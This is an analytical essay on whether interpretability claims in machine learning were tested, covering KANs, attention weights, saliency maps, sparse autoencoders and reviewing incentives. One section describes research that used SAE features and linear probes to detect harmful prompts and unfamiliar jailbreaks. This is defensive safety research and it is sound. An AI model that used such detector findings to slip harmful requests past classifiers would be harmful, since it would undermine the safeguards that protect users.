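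A more basic problem with the label is that the preprint's case for interpretability doesn't apply to this model. That case depends on having learned curves throughout the network. In Hassan's description, splines transform the inputs, but the hidden layers compute weighted sums and put them through a fixed function, as in an MLP.

#### A survey

By November 2024, work on KANs filled a 57-entry timeline in *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (Somvanshi, Javed and colleagues, 2024). The survey lists "high interpretability" as a main feature of the original KAN and of 18 other entries. These 18 include a network that segments images and the model from *KAN 2.0*, but the timeline omits that paper's warning about scale.

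Somvanshi and colleagues also write that Bayesian KANs offer "interpretable, uncertainty-aware predictions essential for medical diagnostics", and cite Hassan. Hassan had cited the preprint in support of a medical model, but the preprint showed that researchers could read small networks they had trained on scientific formulas. None of the three papers measured whether a doctor could understand the medical model.

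The survey does include the missing qualifier, in a section headed "Lack of Interpretability". Somvanshi and colleagues write there that decision trees and linear regression are easier to understand than KANs, that combining many functions can obscure how inputs relate to outputs, and that this matters in healthcare. They recommend adding SHAP and LIME, which people normally use to explain black-box models after the fact. The survey as a whole is balanced, but a reader who only looks up a model in the timeline will see "high interpretability" without these caveats.

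#### Birds in New York

*LabelKAN* (Grimson, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses KANs to predict which of 200 bird species are present at a location in New York state. An ordinary neural network first uses features such as climate and land cover to estimate the chance of finding each species. A separate small KAN for each species then adjusts that species' estimate using the estimates for all 200.

Grimson and colleagues word their claim more carefully than Hassan. They write that KANs "tend to be more compact and interpretable than neural networks", partly because KANs are smaller. Their own KANs have only one hidden layer of eight nodes, but with 200 inputs, each has 1,608 curves, and the 200 KANs together have more than 320,000. They acknowledge that the full model is too large to visualise, and they plot parts of two KANs, showing the five species that contribute most to each prediction.

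Grimson and colleagues also measured the strength of the connections. For the American robin, the most common species, the connection from the robin's own first estimate had a strength of 0.68, and the next strongest, from another species, had 0.21. For the northern shoveler, the rarest, the figures were 0.28 and 0.17. They propose that the KANs make predictions for common species more confident and use other birds as clues to rare ones. This is a reasonable hypothesis from two examples. However, they cite the original preprint for their measure of strength, and *KAN 2.0* had warned that this measure could mislead because it ignores what happens in the rest of the network.

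Ornithologists did take part in this study, and they confirmed that the new map for the least flycatcher was closer to the bird's real range. This checks the predictions but doesn't show whether anyone could understand the curves. The paper's most useful explanation doesn't depend on reading curves either. Grimson and colleagues lowered the first estimate for the great blue heron and found that the predicted presence of bald eagles and several other waterside birds fell by around 10%. Researchers could do the same with an opaque network in place of the KANs.

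#### A heading in a survey

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues place KANs under the heading "Interpretability-by-Design Methods for Intrinsic Interpretability". Liu and colleagues use similar wording in their preprint, calling their model and its training method "by design interpretable". The phrase fairly describes what the designers were trying to do. But a heading is too short to include a limit on model size, and a reader who skims the contents page could easily mistake it for a test result.

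| Paper | Claim | Qualifier | Source cited for the claim | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, April 2024 | KANs are more interpretable than MLPs | Small-scale scientific tasks, in the revised text | Their own experiments | Recovery of known formulas and important inputs; no outside users |
| *KAN 2.0*, August 2024 | KAN curves are more interpretable than MLP weights | Adds that this may hold only for fairly small networks | The preprint and new examples | Recovery of known physical laws |
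| Hassan, August 2024 | KANs allow "interpretable approximations" | No limit on size | The preprint | Predictive accuracy and uncertainty; influential inputs described but not scored |
| Somvanshi and colleagues, November 2024 | KANs have "high interpretability" | Missing from the timeline; stated in a later section | The preprint in the timeline; a later KAN paper in the introduction | None of their own; they review other papers |
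| Grimson and colleagues, 2026 | KANs are "more compact and interpretable" | "Tend to"; partly because they are smaller | None in that sentence; the preprint elsewhere | Connection strengths and predictive accuracy; experts checked a map |
| Barez and colleagues, 2026 | KANs belong with methods that are interpretable by design | None in the heading | None in the heading | None in the heading |

Liu's team strengthened the qualifier, Hassan left it out, and Grimson and colleagues partly restored it two years later. More consistently, the later papers applied the label to larger and different networks without new evidence that people could understand those networks. This is a mild form of amplification, since the papers do contain new data, but on other questions.

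### Reading 884,736 curves

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) tries more directly to measure what KANs offer. It separates the claim that KANs are interpretable from the claim that they can replace MLPs without a loss of performance, since the two often appear together.

For the first claim, Alves and Vicente trained a small language model on 60,000 conversations written in the character of a fish. They replaced the model's usual MLP layers with KAN layers, which gave it 884,736 curves, and they extracted and analysed every one. Only 0.4% were inactive, and 87.8% were clearly not straight lines. They then tried to match the 50 most active curves in each of the six layers to a list of six simple functions, such as a cubic, and found a very close match for 93.3% of these.

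This looks like strong support for the claim, but Alves and Vicente went on to test whether the result depended on their settings. Their curves were splines with very few pieces, so they couldn't take complicated shapes. When the researchers allowed more pieces, the share with a close match collapsed:

| Grid size (more means finer curves) | Close match to a simple function | Error on test data |
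|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.371 |

The curves were simple mostly because the grids were coarse. Training also contributed some of the simplicity, since only about 63% of the curves in an untrained network with the coarsest grid had a close match.

Alves and Vicente treat the three networks as about equally well trained, but the differences in error are larger than the 0.011 they count elsewhere as clearly significant between two architectures. Poorer training could therefore explain part of the collapse, but probably not most of it, since the largest drop came between the first two networks, where the error rose by only 0.024.

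They also ranked the curves by activity and removed the least active ones. Removing 20–25% of the curves this way barely increased the model's error, while removing curves at random increased it far more. A similar method worked about as well on an ordinary MLP, so this isn't a special advantage of KANs.

Alves and Vicente conclude that their analysis "validates the interpretability premise at the level of the full small model", which goes further than their evidence. They showed that software can extract and summarise all the curves, which is useful for researchers who want to inspect or edit a network. But a person looking at each curve for one second would need more than ten days without a break to see them all, and would still have to work out how they combine. In Lipton's terms, the model may be partly decomposable, but nobody could simulate it.

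For the second claim, they trained several kinds of network on about 10 million words of text and tested whether each preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Guessing would score 50%. Two KAN variants and two kinds of MLP all scored between 62.4% and 63.1%, and no design was consistently ahead across the tests. The spline KANs, whose curves Alves and Vicente had analysed, scored lower, around 59% on a shorter version of the test. The interpretability results therefore came from different KANs than the ones that kept up with MLPs, so a claim that KANs are both readable and competitive would have to combine findings from different networks. In two larger experiments, the KAN variants did worse than MLPs, though each experiment was a single training run.

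### A test with people

None of these experiments measured whether people understand a KAN better than they understand another model. Such a study may exist elsewhere in the large literature on KANs.

Researchers could easily turn the story of Alice into an experiment by recruiting real physics students and giving them simulated data from a material whose boundary formula they don't know. Some students would use a KAN, and others would use an MLP with SHAP or a program that searches for formulas directly. The researchers would then count how many students in each group found the right formula and how many were confident in a wrong one. The second count matters because a KAN can produce a neat formula that is false, as it did for the fast-moving particle.

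Repeating the test with networks of 3, 31 and 1,608 curves would also help quantify the warning about scale in *KAN 2.0*. If students did well with 31 curves but no better than the other groups with 1,608, the preprint's claim about small scientific problems would hold, but it would be hard to justify most of the larger models now being called interpretable.

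## What happened when widely repeated claims were tested?

Researchers have seriously tested three well-known interpretability claims: that attention weights explain a language model's output, that saliency maps show what an image classifier responds to, and that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the features a language model uses. The tests showed that researchers could have obtained much of the evidence for each claim even if the claim were false, though no test showed that a method was worthless.

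### Attention weights as explanations

Attention lets a network combine information from different positions in a text. For each output, the network gives every position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers often display the weights as a heatmap over the words, which appears to show which words mattered.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and mentioned as a side benefit that "self-attention could yield more interpretable models". The paper supported this with examples in an appendix, where some attention heads seemed to follow sentence structure. Other researchers had already made stronger claims. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) quote one from 2016: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They cite six more papers that make similar claims, and admit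 that one of the two of them had made such a claim himself.

They knew of no formal test of the idea. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, for tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering questions.

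The weights agreed only weakly with the other measures. On a scale where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical, average agreement across datasets ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with a measure based on gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 with the effect of deleting each word.

Changing a model's attention weights often made little difference to its predictions. For one negative review, the heatmap of the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

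The structure of these networks probably explains much of this. The network makes its prediction from a weighted sum,

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the weight on position $t$ and $h_t$ is the network's internal state there. In a recurrent network, the state at "was" also contains information about the words around it. If every state were the same vector $h$, the sum would equal $h$ whatever the weights were. Real states differ, but the more information they share, the less the weights matter. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradient measure rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

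That result also limits their conclusion. They restrict it to recurrent networks in their introduction, but in the abstract they write that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations", and the title has no restriction. They didn't test transformers, so their experiments don't directly address the 2017 remark.

#### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had produced the alternative attention weights by changing the weights separately while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. A network computes its attention weights from its own parameters, so it might never produce those alternatives.

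Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained new models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that they found good alternatives for recurrent networks on classification tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method didn't produce different weights on those tasks. Alternative explanations therefore exist for some tasks, but the original test made them look easier to find than they are.

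Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones, and on some datasets the models predicted almost as well. In those cases the learned weights contribute little, so a heatmap of them can't explain much about the predictions.

The value of attention weights as explanations is still "an active research question", according to *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), though it says the weights provide "some interpretability". In mechanistic interpretability, researchers often use an attention pattern to form a hypothesis, then test it by switching off or patching the head, as Wang and colleagues did for the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John.

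### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

People tend to believe a saliency map that highlights the bird in a photo of a bird. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to check whether the map depends on what the network learned:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the parameters in the network's last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
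3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

The randomised network can no longer recognise birds, so if its map still looks the same as the trained network's, the map can't be showing how the trained network recognised one.

Some popular methods failed. Guided Backpropagation, for example, produced similar maps even after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several of the network's layers, while plain gradient maps changed. They pointed out that an edge detector can produce similar pictures without using the network at all. A map can therefore look convincing just because it traces outlines in the photo, such as a bird's.

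Binder and colleagues (2023) later showed that the randomization test can mislead too. Uninformative maps can score very well on it. Random noise does, for example, because a new random pattern never resembles the old one. They also showed that strong signals from intact layers tend to affect the output even when the layers after them are random. An accurate map should therefore keep some resemblance to the original, and the test could give a method a lower score for producing one.

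Failing the test badly is still a good reason for suspicion, but passing it is weak evidence that a map is faithful. The scores are also a poor way to rank methods. Researchers later used random networks as a comparison for SAEs as well.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

An early paper on SAEs by Cunningham and colleagues (2023) makes the claim in its title, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. SAEs typically have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually score them automatically. A language model describes the passages that activate a feature, and then a language model uses that description to predict where else the feature is active. The score measures how accurate these predictions are.

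#### High scores from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random parameters, which can't do anything useful with text. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored the features' descriptions.

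For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which each occurrence of a word entered the network as fresh random noise scored near chance. The scores therefore reflected something real that a network has before any training.

Heap and colleagues suggest an explanation. Suppose the input is already a combination of a few features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

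$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. An SAE could find a feature in a random network that is correctly described as "the word Tuesday", even though the network hadn't learned it.

Their other measurements fit this account. In every layer, features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as they would if they represented more abstract ideas.

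The title is broader than the results. Random versions of the smaller models scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and Heap and colleagues mention that Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. An earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, still appears in other papers' reference lists. The new title rightly identifies the metrics as the problem. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming SAEs find only what is in a random network.

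#### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. Each SAE feature has a direction, which it adds to the activations, and a rule for when it is active. One baseline fixed all the directions at random and trained the rest. A second fixed the activation rules at random, except for their thresholds. A third let the directions move during training but kept each one close to its random starting point.

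If standard scores reflect what an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should do much better than these baselines. The results below are for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Baseline | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | Directions kept near random start | 0.79 |
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | Directions fixed at random | 0.58 |
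| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | Directions kept near random start | 0.88 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | Directions fixed at random | 0.70 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | Directions kept near random start | Up to 0.78 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | Directions fixed at random | 0.57–0.62 |

The most damaging result is that an SAE with random directions detected concepts as well as one with learned directions. Both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

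The other close results are less impressive because the baseline that comes closest isn't really random. "Near" the starting point means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle. If the starting direction is $r$ and training favours some direction $f$ at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction that satisfies the constraint can therefore contain a great deal of learned information. The abstract reports that "our baselines match fully-trained SAEs" without saying that the weakest constraint produced most of the matches. Directions that were truly fixed did clearly worse at reproducing activations and editing facts.

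Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations. They built these from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, so they could check which ones each SAE found. When all the features were equally common, three kinds reproduced about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the true features, and one of these three found just 3. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others found 7–9%, mostly the common ones.

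This shows that an SAE can reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong features, but not how often that happens in language models, where features are correlated in ways the artificial data left out. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

#### Missing and divisible features

Even if every feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meaningful, the SAE may miss other features, or its features may be combinations of simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

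One test for completeness was to add features from a larger SAE, one at a time, to a smaller SAE trained on the same network. A feature had supplied missing information if the smaller SAE then reproduced the activations better, and had probably duplicated something already there if it did worse. Features with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to help. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while an SAE with 768 features had nothing like it. Of the 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smaller SAE.

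This count depends on the similarity Leask and colleagues required for a close match, which was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. But SAEs of the same size shared 94% of their features at the 0.7 threshold, so the difference in size must account for most of the 43%.

To test whether features could be divided, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Training rewards SAEs for using few features at once, which encourages them to combine concepts into single features. Describing a blue square takes two active features if colour and shape are separate, but only one if the SAE has a "blue square" feature. A large enough SAE can have a feature for every combination even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

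A language model shown the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts of the Einstein feature include "scientist", but also words that start with a capital E, and the parts of a rugby feature include words that start with R. These spelling clues alone could have helped the language model beat 20%.

Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small language models and did not test very large SAEs, but their results are strong evidence against the hope that an SAE of any one size provides the full list of basic features. They still think SAEs may be useful, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

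#### Patching the wrong direction

Researchers often check what a feature does by patching its direction and seeing whether the output changes. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching can change the output for the wrong reason.

Suppose a network's activations have two directions at right angles, $u$ and $w$. The activations along $u$ differ between a sentence about Paris and one about Rome, but they have no effect on later layers. The activations along $w$ affect later layers, but are the same for both sentences. The network therefore uses neither direction to tell the cities apart.

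If the activations for the two sentences are $x$ and $x + \delta u$, patching $x$ along a direction $v$ with the value from the other sentence gives

$$x' = x + (\delta u \cdot v)\,v.$$

Now let $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the two directions. The result is

$$x' = x + \tfrac{\delta}{2}u + \tfrac{\delta}{2}w.$$

The patch has changed the activations along $w$, which affects later layers. The output may switch from Paris to Rome, and the researcher may conclude that the network stores the city along $v$. Patching $u$ and $w$ separately would expose the mistake, because neither patch would change the output. Later layers don't use $u$, and both sentences have the same value along $w$.

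Lin and Liu cite this work as evidence that validation is not the same as identification. Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some sensible explanations. The example above still shows that a successful patch needs a further check.

#### Detecting harmful prompts

Another test of SAEs is whether they help with a practical task. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using SAE features to detect prompts with harmful intent. They expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than a linear probe, which uses all the activations.

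The team trained its classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 new ones with different jailbreaks. The new prompts also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to find synonyms for the words in a dangerous question. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best single SAE feature did worse, even on the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but less well on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

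Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. They imagined a researcher who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and uses it on new data. Adding SAE classifiers to five ordinary methods slightly lowered the average result. The researcher would have chosen an SAE for 14 datasets, and it was sometimes the wrong choice. SAEs gave no meaningful advantage when training data were scarce or unbalanced, and often did worse than a simple baseline when the test data differed from the training data.

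After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team moved away from basic research on SAEs but kept them as one tool among others.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what such experiments show about SAEs, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not help here because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features. He thinks the results are weaker evidence against SAEs than against the idea that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. An SAE also had little room to do better in the DeepMind test, since the probe was already nearly perfect.

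Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and it scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than a probe trained on the original activations. The probe wasn't limited to a few features, so the SAE must have lost or distorted information about harmful intent.

### The best evidence for SAEs

The best evidence that SAEs can find something a network has learned comes from board games, where researchers know which facts about the board matter. Heap and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs were much better at extracting meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random parameters. The same comparison did not separate trained from random versions of the larger language models. Heap and colleagues warn that language is different because many of its concepts correspond to rare words that even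 a random network keeps apart.

The most promising practical use of SAEs is removing an unwanted shortcut from a classifier. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that predicted people's jobs from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. A person inspected the SAE features that the classifier used and switched off those related to gender. Few other methods can do this without examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still thinks it could help where nobody can collect the right labels or name the words to delete.

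SAEs have also helped researchers find mistakes in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a question mark feature was one of the best at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones. All the questions in their data were harmless, so a classifier could have learned to detect question marks instead of harm. They fixed this before training the linear probe that outperformed the SAE, so the SAE helped improve the probe's training data. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe, so finding such problems may not require an SAE either.

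Karvonen and colleagues also succeeded in stopping a language model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Switching off SAE features worked better than the alternatives when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues consider most such successes niche or contrived.

These results support using SAEs to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Marks was already treating SAEs as a tool for "fancy clustering" with some connection to the model's internal mechanisms. Such clustering is useful, but it provides much less than a complete list of what a model knows.

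Later work in 2026 has continued to question how much SAE scores mean. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the standard benchmarks. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility", meaning that two SAEs can perform similarly without containing the same features. Leask and colleagues found that same-size SAEs mostly agreed, but Paulo and Belrose had reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Researchers who name a feature should therefore check whether it appears in a second SAE.

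### Choosing a baseline

A score means little without a comparison to what a random or trivial method would get. An accuracy of 0.90 for feature descriptions is 0.40 above guessing, but only 0.02 above the accuracy for an SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting points.

The right baseline depends on the claim. If researchers claim a feature reflects something a model learned, they should look for it in an untrained copy of the model. If they claim an SAE's training found the right features, they should compare the SAE with one whose features are partly random. If they claim an SAE is useful, they should compare it with the best simple method for the task. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, an SAE might detect something a model learned but still be worse than a linear probe at flagging harmful prompts.

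Baselines can also be unfair. Korznikov and colleagues used one that could learn a lot, and Smith and colleagues used one that was almost impossible to beat. Researchers should explain what a good or bad result against their baseline would mean, preferably before they run the experiment.

People who want a method to work tend to put more effort into the method than into the baseline. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni's team say they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". The improvements disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

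### Do later papers cite the criticism?

Some papers mention these tests, but with very different amounts of care. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) accurately describes the experiments by Jain and Wallace. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, introduces a list of attention-based methods with the words "Putting aside the ongoing debate", so readers learn that a debate exists but can still treat the methods as established.

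*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) cites both sides together as "subjective studies/statements on how attention is interpretable". The phrase could mean work on whether attention is interpretable, but a hurried reader might think Jain and Wallace claim that it is. "Subjective" is also an odd description of their paper, which measured correlations across about ten datasets.

Criticism of SAEs is reaching other specialists. Joshi and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues for the finding that random structure can get high scores. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a paper on SAE reliability, cites both Leask and Korznikov. Barez and colleagues devote a section of their survey to the problems of SAEs, including features that change from one training run to the next.

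Corrections can lose accuracy too. Lin and Liu report that about one-third of the features in Leask's larger SAE were missing from the smaller one. That figure doesn't appear in Leask's paper, where the share for the smallest pair of SAEs works out to 43%.

These are individual examples, mostly from papers about interpretability methods, whose writers are especially likely to know the criticism. None of these papers counts how often a claim appears with or without the criticism, so they don't show how quickly claims are corrected. Someone could measure this by collecting papers that cite the original SAE work, sorting them by date, and recording how many also cite a critical test.

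It would be more informative to count how many papers with automated description scores also report the score of a random baseline. A paper can cite Heap and colleagues in its introduction and still report a score of 0.90 without a baseline for comparison.

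## Why do authors and reviewers let untested claims through, and what would change that?

Authors can publish an untested claim without meaning to mislead anyone. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe four habits that weaken machine learning papers, two of which apply directly to the word "interpretable".

Untested claims get through partly because authors present speculation as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's activations during training, attributed its benefit to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of activations as training goes on, but didn't specify how to measure those changes. A later paper called it "well-known" that this shift makes networks hard to train, although other research suggests that the explanation may be wrong.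 The explanation was probably easier to believe because the technique works.

The other habit is using words whose everyday meaning implies more than the authors have shown. Researchers say "reading comprehension", for example, when they mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. Lipton and Steinhardt also give interpretability as an example of a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs several meanings together.

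If a paper defines interpretability as having few rules, it can correctly call a ten-rule list for loan decisions more interpretable than a forty-rule competitor, but most readers will conclude that loan officers understand the list. If the paper adds that the list helps officers explain decisions to applicants, that claim is a guess written in the same style as the results.

Authors can easily keep guesses apart from results. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, for doing this. The paper compares dropout to sexual reproduction only in a section headed "Motivation", where readers would not mistake the comparison for a finding.

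Lipton and Steinhardt took their examples from their own papers and those of established researchers, to avoid singling out students. The examples show that competent people have these habits, but not how common they are. Lipton and Steinhardt call the habits trends in their title, but in the text they only "speculate" that the habits are on the rise.

### Which causes has anyone measured?

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest several causes: complacency after the field's successes, rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and incentives from the press and investors. They also blame the single round of conference review. A reviewer who rejects a paper with strong results can't be sure that the authors will fix its flaws, or that the next reviewers will notice them, so accepting it may seem the best option. They label all of this speculation too.

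Growth in submissions is the easiest explanation to document. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, report that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade. They took the figure from a news site. They also say the number of qualified reviewers has grown far more slowly, but give no count.

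Reviewers disagree about which papers to accept. In 2021 NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. If the conference had rerun the process, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed. Whether anyone objects to an unsupported use of "interpretable" may therefore depend partly on which reviewers a paper gets. But the experiment can't show how often both committees missed the same problem. Such shared misses are more worrying here, because most reviewers use the word themselves.

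Some reviewers now have a language model write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects AI-written text, estimated that AI had entirely written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. The company benefits from concern about such text, and its detector can make mistakes. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that overclaiming has become easier, because a language model could be stricter about wording than a tired volunteer.

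Authors may have an incentive to use promotional language. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Stavrova and colleagues, which found that publications with such language in their abstracts get more citations and public attention. The language may not be the cause, since authors may promote their best work hardest, and that work may have earned the attention anyway.

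Researchers have measured growth, disagreement and the rewards that go with promotional writing, but these measurements don't show that any of the three causes unmeasured interpretability claims. A direct test would be to send each reviewer one of two versions of the same paper, identical except that one calls its model "interpretable" and the other calls it "short". If the first version got higher scores, reviewers would be rewarding the word itself.

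#### Why an honest author might skip the user study

The following calculation, with invented numbers, shows how incentives could produce untested claims without any dishonesty. Suppose reviewers accept 25% of papers that call a model interpretable and report no user study. A study that finds a clear benefit raises the chance to 35%, and one that finds no benefit lowers it to 10%. If $p$ is the chance that the study finds a benefit, running it pays off only when

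$$0.35p + 0.10(1-p) > 0.25,$$

which means $p > 0.6$. An author who thinks the odds are even would lower the chance of acceptance to 22.5% by running the study, and would have to pay for it as well. The authors who do run studies would mostly be those who already expect good news.

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. A reviewer who would have accepted the loan paper with no user study shouldn't reject it because an honest study had a disappointing result. If all reviewers followed this rule, the 10% in the example would rise to 25%, and running a study would never hurt an author's chances. The authors would still have to change the claim to fit the result.

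### Scoring overstatement in ICLR and NeurIPS papers

James and colleagues tried to measure how far authors' wording goes beyond their evidence. They collected 659 ICLR papers and 213 NeurIPS papers, together with their peer reviews, and used eight language models to annotate them:

1. The models read every sentence in the abstract and introduction and voted on whether it was one of the authors' own claims. This produced 10,641 claims.
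2. For each claim, they picked out the sentences, figures and tables in the rest of the paper that supported it, again by majority vote.
3. Each model scored the claim against this evidence from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). It did this first with the paper alone, and then again with each peer review as extra context.

The method compares a claim only with evidence in the same paper, so a high score doesn't mean the claim is false. A claim could look overstated even if an earlier, cited paper supports it well.

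James and colleagues used only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score. This makes the reviews more consistent but leaves out the papers that reviewers disagreed about, and some of those disagreements may have been about overstatement. There is also a small mistake in the count of claims. The three parts of the dataset add up to 10,568, which is 73 fewer than the stated total.

#### Do the scores agree with people?

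In manual checks of the first two steps, the models were right about more than 98% of 200 sentences and more than 91% of 100 pairs of claims and evidence.

Overstatement is harder to judge. Two people with PhD-level expertise each rated 30 claims on a five-point scale. Agreement between their ratings and the models' scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. James and colleagues call this substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. James and colleagues don't report how well the two raters agreed with each other, so it's unclear whether the models' scores were inaccurate or the task was ambiguous.

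The human raters judged each claim alongside the evidence that the models had selected. If the models had left out an important experiment, the claim would have looked overstated to everyone.

#### What the scores show

*RIGOURATE* doesn't report what share of claims were overstated, so it can't support a statement like "half of machine learning papers exaggerate". Its abstract says scientific rigour "tends to be sidelined in favour of bold statements", but the study didn't measure such a tendency.

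James and colleagues found that claims with high scores contained more words that express certainty or completeness, such as "guaranteed" and "fully", and slightly fewer words that point to evidence, such as "demonstrate". They also reworded a claim from one paper while keeping the evidence the same. A version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1, and one beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85. This is a useful check that the scores respond to wording. But they list it among their contributions as showing what overstatement "often" stems from, and a case study of one paper can't show how often overstatement has a particular cause.

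Adding the peer reviews raised the average score by only 0.028. Perhaps reviewers rarely mention overstatement, or the models' scores already reflected most of what reviewers would criticise. The average is consistent with both explanations.

A scorer of this kind could easily miss untested interpretability claims. "Our model is interpretable" contains no strong words like "fully" or "guaranteed", and the scorer might count a figure with a few tidy curves as supporting evidence. James and colleagues don't report separate scores for interpretability claims, but researchers could extract those claims from the dataset and ask people to rate them.

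### What do conferences ask reviewers to check?

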